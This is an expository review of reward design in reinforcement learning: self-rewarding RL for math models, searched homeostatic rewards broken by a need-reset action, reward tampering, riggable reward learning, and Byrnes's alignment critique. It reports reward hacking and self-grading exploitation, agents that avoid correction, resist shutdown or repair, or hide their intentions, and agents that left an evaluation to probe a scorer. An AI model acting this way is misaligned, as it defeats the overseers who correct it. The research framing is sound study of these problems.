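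If the rewards mostly draw on existing knowledge, models that know more should benefit more. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a model's prior ability largely decides whether training is stable. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty and found that a small model gained 45 points on the easiest questions and 17 on the hardest. He and colleagues used how long a model trains before collapsing as a measure of its prior knowledge. Among seven models, those that lasted longer with the majority reward also gained more from training with known answers. They say the measure requires no known answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct, which can't be determined without the answers.

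### Grading arithmetic

He and colleagues tested self-grading on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. Finding a solution may take many attempts, but checking it takes one calculation. Two small Qwen models trained on 4,000 puzzles with their own verdicts on their answers as the reward, and both did better than with an entropy reward. After about 200 updates the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the models were learning to write answers that they would wrongly grade as correct. The accuracy then recovered to above 50%, and the models kept improving at the puzzles.

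One version of the smaller model could already follow instructions, and its score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The training worked on this version with either of two grading prompts, but on the base version with only one.

He and colleagues class this reward as external, along with compilers and proof checkers, because it relies on solutions being easier to check than to find. But the verdict is still text that the model writes. Its accuracy dropped when the answers changed and depended on the wording of the prompt, which wouldn't happen with a calculator. Self-grading worked here because the check was easy. On a problem that is harder to check, a model that forgets that some numbers are divisible by both 2 and 5 may well forget this again when it grades its answer of 70.

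### In what sense are these rewards intrinsic?

The papers usually call the majority, confidence and entropy rewards intrinsic because they come from the model itself. This report calls such rewards internal. They are also intrinsic in the narrower sense, because the model gets them for agreeing with itself or being confident, not for succeeding at mathematics. Zhao and colleagues connect their method with research on intrinsic motivation, including Oudeyer and Kaplan's work.

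Most rewards for curiosity push an agent towards new experience by rewarding it when something surprises it. Rewards based on a model's own judgement instead reinforce what it would probably have said anyway. An entropy reward, for example, is higher when the model's next word is more predictable. Unlike the foraging bird's exploration bonus, the majority reward also doesn't fall with repetition, so it gives a model that answers every question the same way no reason to change.

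The model computes the reward, or at least produces everything that goes into it, but it didn't choose to value agreement. Designers chose that because people and programs that reach the same answer by different routes are often right. The agents with the thirst penalty didn't choose it either, but a search found that penalty by measuring how much they ate. Nobody has yet given a general account of when agreement is a reliable enough sign that an answer is true. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this gap as an obstacle to designing these methods.

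Researchers still use known answers to choose among these rewards, tune the settings and decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems with their answers, about 174 in all, and stopped training when the model's score on them peaked. At that point the model was also close to its best on the other tests. The majority reward was still rising, so it could not have shown them when to stop.

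## Searched rewards when the agent can reset its own needs

A search like the one in the thirst world should reject a reward that makes a model answer every question the same way, but it can reject a reward only for failures that occur during the search. Chase Metoyer tested this limit in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a preprint from November 2026. Metoyer searched for reward functions built from simple needs, then gave new agents an action that reset those needs.

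### Reward as the relief of a need

Such reward functions are a modern version of Hull's drive theory. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities hᵢ, such as its temperature and blood sugar. Each quantity has a set point hᵢ*, its ideal value, and the drive is the overall distance from the set points:

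D(h) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how much large deviations count. As with the robot's missing charge, the reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

This is called homeostatic reward, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its internal state steady. Suppose n is 2, m is 1 and the animal has only one need. If its blood sugar is 0.8 below the set point, its drive is 0.64. A meal that raises its blood sugar by 0.2 lowers the drive to 0.36, which gives a reward of 0.28. If the deficit is only 0.3, the same meal gives a reward of 0.08, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

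Without discounting, if an animal gets hungry and then eats until it is back where it started, its rewards add up to zero, however long it was hungry. Keramati and Gutkin proved that if the animal discounts future rewards, the policy that earns the most reward also minimises the discounted sum of its deviations from the set points. They offer this as a reason for animals to discount.

Homeostatic reward is almost the same as potential-based shaping with a potential of −D, except that shaping multiplies the new potential by γ. Without that factor, the agent receives an extra penalty of (1 − γ)D at every step, where D is the remaining drive. With γ = 0.99 and a drive of 0.64, the penalty is 0.0064 per step.

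The theory also covers actions animals take before a need arises. In one experiment, animals repeatedly received a cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. When the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up in advance made the later deviation smaller and therefore less punishing. Others have since applied the theory to salt appetite, in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, and to eating over long periods, in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

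### A search over four needs

Metoyer's agents lived in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. They had four needs, and each could be relieved by one kind of event: seeing a view that was new in that episode, picking up an object, dropping an object, or toggling a door or box. Toggling meant opening or closing a door, or opening a box. Every need h started each episode at 0.5 and changed at each step as follows:

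h ← h + g − s·e, kept between 0 and 1

Here e is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, s is the relief the event gives, and g is the rate at which the need refills. The drive and the reward are

V(h) = Σ wₖhₖ²

r = V(before) − V(after)

where the sum covers the four needs. This is close to the formula above with n = 2, m = 1 and every set point at zero. The addition is a weight wₖ between −1 and 1 for each need, and a negative weight turns relief into a punishment. The agent received this reward on top of the task reward.

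Each need has a weight, a relief and a refill rate, which makes twelve numbers in total to search over. Metoyer ran two searches, each with 120 candidates. One drew candidates at random. The other used CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and, after each round, shifts and reshapes it towards the candidates that did best.

Agents trained with each of the 240 candidates three times on each of two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. UnlockPickup also involves a key and a locked door. The three best candidates from each of the two searches then had ten more runs on each task. This made 1,560 training runs, and the later tests took another 340.

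A candidate's score was the agents' average success rate over the whole of training, measured as the mean area under the training curve. An agent that learns early therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same level late.

On the extra runs, the best CMA-ES candidate's score fell from 0.707 to 0.587, and the scores of the other two CMA-ES finalists also fell. Luck in selection could explain these drops, but it doesn't explain why all three finalists from the random search improved. The new runs used different random seeds, which may have made the tasks easier or harder.

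Random search did slightly better on these runs, with 0.632 for its winner and 0.596 for the CMA-ES winner. Metoyer suggests that success depended mainly on four yes-or-no choices: positive weights on pickups and toggles, and no refill for either. A random draw gets all four right one time in 16, so 120 draws should include seven or eight such candidates.

These are the numbers in the CMA-ES winner:

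| Need | Weight | Relief | Refill per step | Reward for the first event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.928 | 0.0039 | 0.14 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.690 | 0 | 0.10 |

The need for pickups starts at 0.5, and one pickup relieves more than that, so the first pickup empties it. The need never refills, so only the first pickup in an episode earns a reward. The same is true of drops and toggles.

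### A task the search had not used

Metoyer then trained new agents on KeyCorridor, a task that had played no part in either search. The agent has to find a key in a side room and use it to open a locked door, and there are several other doors. Metoyer had published the hypotheses and statistical tests before the search began. The figures below are mean areas over 20 runs, and a run counts as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end of training:

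| Reward added to the task reward | KeyCorridor | KeyCorridor runs solved | UnlockPickup | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.286 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.603 |
| Random-search winner | 0.298 | 0 | 0.294 | 0.867 |
| CMA-ES winner | 0.457 | 4 | 0.349 | 0.837 |
| Hand-designed satiation reward | 0.768 | 20 | 0.073 | 0.903 |

On KeyCorridor, the new task, the CMA-ES winner clearly beat the random-search winner, the novelty bonus and the task reward alone. On the two training tasks, the tests showed no difference between the winners of the two searches. Each search contributed only one reward function, so the KeyCorridor result is weak evidence of which search method is better.

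The reward does transfer, but the tasks are fairly similar. All three involve fetching a key and opening a door, so rewarding pickups and toggles is useful in each. The task reward and the novelty bonus were also weak baselines. Metoyer kept a new task only if at least one of them reached an area of 0.05 in a trial, and on KeyCorridor the better one reached 0.053.

The satiation reward did best on KeyCorridor at least partly because its designer had chosen the events that mattered there. It counted only picking up the key and opening the locked door, whereas the searched rewards counted picking up any object and opening any door. On UnlockPickup, where it counted general events as the searched rewards did, it did much worse than either of them.

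Metoyer suggests that an agent with the reward that won the CMA-ES search uses up its need to toggle on the first door it opens, and is then no longer drawn to the locked one. This is plausible but untested. The records don't show which doors the agents opened, and the satiation reward's needs also refilled, so either difference could explain the gap.

### One press for everything

One of MiniGrid's seven actions, "done", has no effect in these tasks. For the last experiment, Metoyer made "done" set all four needs to zero. New agents then learned DoorKey with the CMA-ES winner, 20 with the reset and 20 without it.

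A press on the first step takes every need from 0.5 to 0. Since 0.5² is 0.25, it pays

0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.25 × 2.558 ≈ 0.64

This is the sum of the last column in the table of needs. The agent gets at once what it could otherwise earn by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it and opening a door.

The searched reward can't yield more than this in any episode. The undiscounted rewards in an episode add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, and the drive can't go below zero because all four weights are positive. Discounting can't raise this limit. Pressing again later brings no net gain, because the agent loses as much reward while its need for new views grows as it gains from the next press.

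With the reset available, the mean area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4. Metoyer had predicted a collapse before the test because the reward for an early press was positive. The agents also did worse than agents given only the task reward, whose area was 0.286. That comparison is weaker because the two groups used different random seeds and no planned test covered it.

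Metoyer's agents pressed on only 7.9% of steps in the last tenth of training, while an agent choosing among the seven actions at random would press on 14.3%. By contrast, in a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a lever so persistently that they neglected food and sleep. This sort of behaviour in machines is usually called "wireheading", after such electrodes.

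Their behaviour had stayed fairly random. Their policies ended with an entropy of 1.52, out of a maximum of 1.95, while agents without the reset ended at 0.39. Metoyer had decided in advance to call the result "wireheading-like" if the area was low enough and agents pressed more than once per episode, but later admitted that the second condition was too easy to meet. A random agent would press many times in a long episode. The experiment therefore shows that the reset ruined learning, but not that the agents became fixated on it.

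### Why the agents failed to learn

Metoyer (2026) had already reported this collapse in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, with the hand-designed satiation reward. That reward had three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, and all of them refilled. On DoorKey, agents with the reset solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a smaller version of KeyCorridor, they solved it in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

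These agents would have earned more reward by solving the task than by giving it up. The three needs started at 0.5, so an episode without success could earn at most 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. Metoyer worked out good solutions for 200 layouts of each task, and in every layout an agent that pressed once or twice and solved the task earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

The same reasoning applies to the CMA-ES winner. A typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps to solve, and success in that time gives a reward of 0.976. An agent that presses once and then solves the task therefore receives about 1.6 before discounting, compared with at most 0.64 for one that only presses.

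The way the searched reward works explains part of the collapse. After one press, the needs for pickups, drops and toggles stay at zero for the rest of the episode, so fetching the key and opening the door no longer earn any searched reward. These intermediate rewards had made learning easier, and a new agent acting at random has a 95% chance of pressing within 20 steps, probably before it finds the key. Losing these rewards could bring agents down to the level of those trained on the task reward alone, but it doesn't explain why they might do worse.

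Metoyer attributes that to the learning algorithm, PPO. It estimates how much better each action turned out than expected, and in these experiments it rescaled the estimates in every batch to have the same spread. A nearly random agent presses often and rarely reaches the goal. The many small rewards for pressing may therefore obscure the occasional reward for success.

Metoyer says that this is untested. Turning off the rescaling didn't help agents with the reset, but agents with only the task reward then failed in all 20 runs too, so the comparison is inconclusive. The training records show that the agents failed to learn the task rather than forgetting it. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs on DoorKey. It later failed in 77 of those, and only 7 of the 77 showed partial learning beforehand. All of these experiments also used one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly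 the same settings. Changing how strongly it encourages random behaviour, for instance, might change the result.

A charge for pressing restored learning. With the satiation reward on DoorKey, the results were:

| Cost per press | Runs solved, out of 20 | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer expected the learning agents to keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and predicted that only 3 of 20 would solve the task, but all 20 solved it.

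The penalty works only if the designer knows about the reset. Metoyer advises people who search for reward functions to search in worlds that include the exploits they can foresee. This advice has the same limit, because it doesn't cover exploits they fail to foresee.

There is some evidence that a search deals with exploits that agents can use during the search. With the satiation reward and no reset, agents could repeatedly relieve the need for grasping by dropping the key and picking it up again. On DoorKey, 18 of 20 agents fell into this habit when the needs refilled fully in 30 steps, and none did when refilling took 160 steps. The later searches ran in worlds where agents could do the same thing, and in both winning rewards the need for pickups doesn't refill at all. Nobody has tested whether the exploit is why the searches produced those refill rates.

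### Tampering with the reward function or with its input

Picking up the same key repeatedly exploits a badly designed reward, whereas resetting the needs interferes with the process that computes the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use the term "reward tampering" only for this kind of interference, which they divide into two types.

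Reward function tampering means changing the rule that produces the reward in a way the designer assumed wouldn't happen. The robot in the corridor would do this if it edited its own code to give a reward of 100 for charging instead of 1. An agent also tampers if it steers how its reward function is learned, for example by influencing the feedback used to train it.

Input tampering leaves the reward rule unchanged but breaks the link between the world and the rule's inputs. The robot would do this if it rigged its battery gauge to show a jump without any charging. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Metoyer classes the reset as input tampering because the reward formula stays the same and only the needs it takes as input change.

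In 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought that most reinforcement-learning agents weren't yet capable of serious tampering. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test left their evaluation and attacked another company's systems. The research organisation METR found that the agents' most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked, according to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

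### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent that can rewrite its reward function seems bound to want a more generous one. Schmidhuber proposed a way round this in 2007, for programs that can change any part of their own code, and Everitt and colleagues call it current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. Let Sₜ be the state at time t and Θₜ the reward function in force at that time. An ordinary agent, making a plan at time k, tries to maximise

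Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

so a plan that changes Θ can raise the total. An agent with the new design instead maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

which scores every future state by the reward function it has now.

Suppose the robot is in cell 4, next to the charger, with γ = 0.9. It can charge at once, or spend one step editing its code and then charge:

| Plan | Ordinary agent's estimate | Estimate by the current reward function |
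|---|---|---|
| Charge now | 1 | 1 |
| Edit the code, then charge | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

The ordinary agent edits its code, while the other agent goes straight to the charger because, by its current standard, the edit would only waste a step.

Whether such an agent accepts corrections depends on how it expects to behave later. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the agent should collect diamonds but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. If the agent foresees that it would stop collecting rocks after the correction, it avoids the user, because collecting fewer rocks scores worse under its current reward function. An agent could instead plan as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions. It would then have no reason to avoid the user, but no reason to seek the user out either,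 so it may go on collecting rocks indefinitely. It may also act in ways that leave it unable to achieve a corrected goal when one arrives.

One assumption behind the design is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people or other machines can inspect the function, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

The design also does not stop input tampering. If the robot plans to rig its gauge, it can predict the false reading, and its current reward function will give that reading a reward of 1. Metoyer's reset causes the same problem, because the agent's existing formula gives an early press a value of about 0.64.

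For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss two other remedies. The first is to let the reward depend on the history of what the agent did and observed, so that it can withhold reward when the gauge jumps after some rewiring. If any fixed policy reliably does the task, a suitable reward function of this kind must exist, because it could reward following that policy and nothing else. They point out that this isn't much help in practice, since programming the policy directly would usually be easier. A designer needs a rule that recognises success however the agent achieves it. The penalty for pressing is a simple history-based reward, but it works only for an exploit the designer has already identified.

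The other remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest readings. A robot that has rigged its battery gauge can still believe that the battery is flat, so it would get no reward if the reward depended on believing the battery was charged. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

It is harder to see how this would apply to Metoyer's agents, because their need for pickups is just a number in a program. When a press sets that number to zero, the need really is zero. The agent has no false reading to detect, as it would if a gauge misreported a battery's charge. The designer would have to base the reward on something the agent can't change by resetting its needs, such as whether it had picked up a key.

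These designs all aim to remove an agent's reasons for tampering, but Everitt and colleagues leave the incentives created by intrinsic rewards to later work. Metoyer's agents failed even though solving the task would have earned them more than only pressing. Checking that the best plan includes the task is therefore not enough, because a learning agent may never find that plan.

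## Where an agent's reward should be located

Metoyer's agents could reset their needs because one of their actions changed the numbers from which the program computed their reward. One remedy is to keep those numbers where the agent can't reach them. However, a reward's location can mean three things: which side of the line between agent and environment it falls on, who can change it, and whether the trained agent aims at it. Moving the reward across that line in a diagram doesn't determine who can change it or what the agent aims at.

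### The line between agent and environment

Sutton and Barto's textbook places the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control. Anything the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to its environment, even if it is inside a robot's body. The reward is also part of the environment, because it defines the agent's task, and an agent that could set its reward at will would have no task left. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still be unable to alter it.

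The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has proposed that the environment should supply only observations and that the agent should translate them into reward. This much is compatible with the textbook, because in Barto and colleagues' diagram with the critic inside the organism, the organism does the translating. But the part of the organism that learns can't change the translation, and Goldberg thinks the agent should be able to.

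Each location has practical advantages. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, points out that if the reward belongs to the environment, every agent there faces the same one, so researchers can compare agents fairly. If the agent computes its own reward, whoever builds the environment doesn't have to design one, and the signal may be easier for the agent to interpret. A fitness function can still rank agents whatever rewards they learn from, as it did in the thirst and boxes experiments, so Mathewson goes too far in thinking that fair comparison then becomes impossible.

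When researchers say that a game supplies the reward, they usually mean that a person wrote the reward into the game's code. Mathewson gives several examples. A program that learns Go gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The traditional rules don't always settle who has won, so the program's designers had to adopt a version that a computer can score. Sony's designers first rewarded their racing agent for its progress around the track. If an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it safely instead of overtaking, so the designers added a reward for passing. Nobody has written such code for the world outside games, so an agent that works there has to get its reward another way.

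### Can an agent choose its own reward?

If an agent can change how it translates observations into reward, it might choose a reward that is always high. Suppose the robot in the corridor can adopt any reward function with values up to 1, and picks the one that maximizes its return. It will give itself 1 at every step. Since arriving at the charger ends the run, a robot that goes straight there from cell 4 has a return of 1, while one that never arrives has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. The robot will therefore avoid the charger. If arriving didn't end the run, every policy would have a return of 10, and the robot would have nothing to learn.

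A more capable system could do the same with hardware. *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* describes one that makes its reward sensor always report the maximum, then tries to stop anyone from shutting it down or repairing the sensor.

To prevent this, something other than the new reward has to evaluate the change. The agent's current reward function can do this, as in the current-RF optimisation that Everitt and colleagues describe. A slower process can also do it. In one arrangement Mathewson describes, evolution produces the reward function and the agent can't modify it during its life. In Zheng and colleagues' method, the intrinsic reward changes throughout training, but only in the direction that should raise the extrinsic return.

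In all these designs, the reward function can be inside the agent, and in some it can change while the agent is learning. But the agent can't freely change the standard for revising the reward function. Goldberg's proposal can therefore work, but only if Sutton and Barto's rule applies to that standard.

### Learning a reward function by asking people

People could instead supply the standard, and the agent could learn its reward function from them. But an agent that acts while it learns may be able to steer what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when this can happen.

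In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Success comes more easily to a banker than to a doctor, so the child will earn 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". How much the child can influence the result depends on how the parents answer:

| How the parents answer | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" |
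|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| Each answers independently, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| The mother says "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% |

If the parents are certain to disagree in this way, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if, at every point,

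𝔼[R | h, π] is the same for every policy π

where h is the history so far and R is the reward function the agent will end up with. Nothing the agent does can then shift the reward function it should expect to learn. When the parents answer independently, the process passes this test, because the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks.

But the child still has some influence. If the mother happens to favour banking and the father medicine, the choice of parent decides the career, even though the child can't know in advance which way. Only parents who always agree make the process uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change:

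P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The sum covers every possible environment μ. Here the child is only finding out which kind of family it lives in.

An agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but can still be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program then earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance after the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will choose the swap and then lose.

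A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever career it pursues. The child will still ask her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 after asking her and only 1 after asking the father. Asking her maximises the child's expected reward, even though it is worse for either career.

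Armstrong and colleagues also proved that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This offers only limited reassurance. The equivalent process may need odd reward functions. With independent parents, for example, a child whose parents both favour banking would have to value banking at 1.5 times its usual reward and medicine at −0.5 times. The two processes also have the same best policies, so if an agent benefits from swapping its goals under one, it also benefits under the other.

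### What would they have said?

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what would have happened without the agent's interference. Suppose an agent must maximise whatever reward somebody writes on a piece of paper in an hour's time. The agent can do the writing itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that somebody *would* have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing on the paper, because doing so doesn't change what would have been written.

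They tested this in a grid of 12 cells. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Every step costs 0.1. Collecting the money earns a banker 10, and collecting the stethoscope earns a doctor 1. Until it asks someone, the ordinary agent gives each reward function a weight of one half. The counterfactual agent uses the answer that the mother would give if it went straight to her, and Armstrong and colleagues treated this as the correct reward function:

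| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | True reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either one equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

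When the mother is certain to say "banker", the ordinary agent walks over to hear an answer it could have predicted, because its reward function is set only when it hears the answer. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids them because it prefers half the reward for a banker to all the reward for a doctor.

The counterfactual agent succeeded partly by definition, because the experimenters judged both agents by the answer it was built to use. They could as easily have used the father's answer. The grid also made the counterfactual simple to work out. In a larger world, an agent would have to infer what people would have said in situations that never occurred, and somebody would have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the problem of definition. They add that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost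 certainly be riggable. The features that let people correct a reward function therefore also give the agent a chance to influence it.

### Rewards from measured outcomes

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues for basing rewards on the consequences of an agent's actions rather than on people's opinions of them. Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action before seeing its consequences. An agent that learns from such judgements can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues, so the expert's understanding limits its performance.

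"Welcome to the Era of Experience" recommends grounded rewards, signals that come from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty. An expert's approval of the cake's recipe is not grounded, because the expert judges the recipe before seeing the result. Rewarding a language model for matching its own most common answer is not grounded either, because agreement among the model's answers measures nothing outside the model.

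One of their examples is AlphaProof, the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a system that checks formal proofs. The checker's verdict doesn't depend on whether a proof looks promising to a mathematician. Few areas have such a checker, though. A correct formal proof is what AlphaProof is supposed to produce, while a health assistant's heart-rate readings are only evidence about health.

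Silver and Sutton recognise that no single signal would suit an assistant that serves many users with different goals. They suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would report how satisfied they were, and these reports would adjust the combination over time.

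This has the same two levels as Sorg's optimal reward problem. User satisfaction corresponds to the objective reward, and the changing mixture of measurements is the reward from which the agent learns. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton similarly describe the mixture as an intrinsic reward function that serves an overall objective of human feedback. A small amount of feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

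### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful agents will probably learn mainly from experience, but argues that this plan would make them dangerous. If the reward depends on the number of steps a wearable tracker records, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and real steps, a powerful enough agent can force the user to exercise. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish might begin by acquiring money to pay tutors or bribe the examiner.

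Silver suggested in a podcast that feedback would prevent such outcomes, because a system that noticed people's distress would change what it was optimising. He also said that an enormous amount of research was still needed. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for signs of happiness can earn more reward by forcing people to show them, or by changing the people.

Byrnes also doesn't think the two levels help. Suppose the network chooses among mixtures of 100 measurements, a set he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every mixture leads a powerful agent to do something harmful, it doesn't matter how cleverly the network chooses.

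He offers examples and a challenge, but no proof, to support the claim that every mixture is harmful. He invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function so that he can show how an agent would exploit it. The examples also assume that the agent can carry out such plans. An assistant that can only send messages can't force anyone onto a treadmill, though it might still encourage a user to exercise too much.

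Byrnes accepts that designers can control today's agents by watching what they do, switching them off when something goes wrong, and changing the reward. He expects this to keep working for some time, but argues that it will fail once agents plan well enough to treat the designers' corrections as obstacles to get around, for instance by hiding what they intend to do. His disagreement with Silver and Sutton is therefore mostly about whether people will still be able to correct a reward function when the agent is much more capable. Silver and Sutton's plan relies on user feedback during learning, so Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning implies that it is almost certainly riggable. Byrnes has the stronger argument here, because a faulty mixture of measurements may also reward the agent for influencing the feedback meant to correct that mixture.

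A shorter time horizon would reduce the danger. An agent that has to improve someone's fitness within the next hour gains little from a plan to acquire money. But Byrnes points out that this gives up long-term planning, one of the abilities Silver and Sutton most want. He also notes a disagreement within DeepMind about effective strategies that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton welcome them, while the developers of MONA, a method for preventing reward hacking over many steps, regard them as a danger. Human prejudgement limits what an agent can achieve, but it also lets people reject a plan before it does harm.

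Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists. People have innate social drives that make them care about one another, and he hopes that something similar could work in a machine. He says nobody yet knows how those drives work in the brain.

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

The examples of forced exercise assume that the agent will do whatever earns the most reward. According to an influential argument in AI safety research, training usually doesn't produce such agents. Reward can shape an agent's policy without becoming the agent's goal. An agent "pursues reward" in this sense if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

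The argument begins with how policy-gradient learning works. In its simplest form, the update after an action a in state s is

θ ← θ + αG∇log π(a|s)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and G is the return that followed. A high return makes the action more likely in similar states. The return affects the size of the update, but the policy itself takes in only the state. After training, an engineer could delete the reward function, and the robot would still go to the charger.

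Suppose cell 1 also has a button that gives a reward of 100 and ends the run. The robot starts in cell 3 and has already learned to step right 99% of the time. It will reach the button before the charger in only about one run in 10,000, and until it does, no update will make pressing the button more likely. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy generally require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An agent in the real world can't do that, because some actions would destroy it.

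If the robot presses the button by accident, a return that large may quickly change its habits. Proponents of the argument therefore advise designers to keep the button away from an agent until it can foresee how pressing it would change the agent. They expect that an agent that cares about charging will then avoid the button, because pressing it would make the agent care about something else.

### Agents that plan

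The argument explicitly concerns policy-gradient methods without a model, such as PPO and the simpler algorithm REINFORCE. PPO also learns to estimate returns, but it uses the estimates only to calculate updates, so the policy never receives the reward as an input.

An agent that plans with a model and a reward function, by contrast, can pursue reward from its first run. If the robot's model includes the button, the robot compares 0.9 × 100 = 90 for going left with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for going right, and heads left to the button. Sorg's foraging bird planned this way, so reward was its goal by design. Some critics of the argument would therefore weaken its conclusion from "agents won't try to maximise reward" to "agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward".

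However, Byrnes points out that many designs judge a plan by the value function, which the agent learned from past rewards, rather than by the reward function. Suppose the robot learned its values before anyone installed the button. It values cell 2 at 0.81 and cell 4 at 1, so it goes right, even if its model includes the new button on the left. It would correct its values after pressing the button, but it may never press it.

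Byrnes gives the example of a person who never tries an addictive drug because they expect addiction to be bad, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug. An alcoholic may go further and choose to lower their own reward from drinking by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so that what they find rewarding comes to match what they already value.

This means that an agent may refuse to tamper with its reward, which designers want, but it may also refuse a correction or alter its reward function in a way nobody intended. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes adds that an agent which never stops learning won't misjudge a new situation for long, because experience soon corrects its values. Unfortunately, the exceptions are actions that it can't undo, such as copying itself to another computer, and situations that it deliberately avoids, such as pressing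 a button that would change its goals.

### The comparison with evolution

Evolution is the standard counterexample to the argument that, because training selects agents for high reward, the resulting agents should want reward. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but they mostly want food, sex, safety and company. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, selection even produced agents that found poison rewarding.

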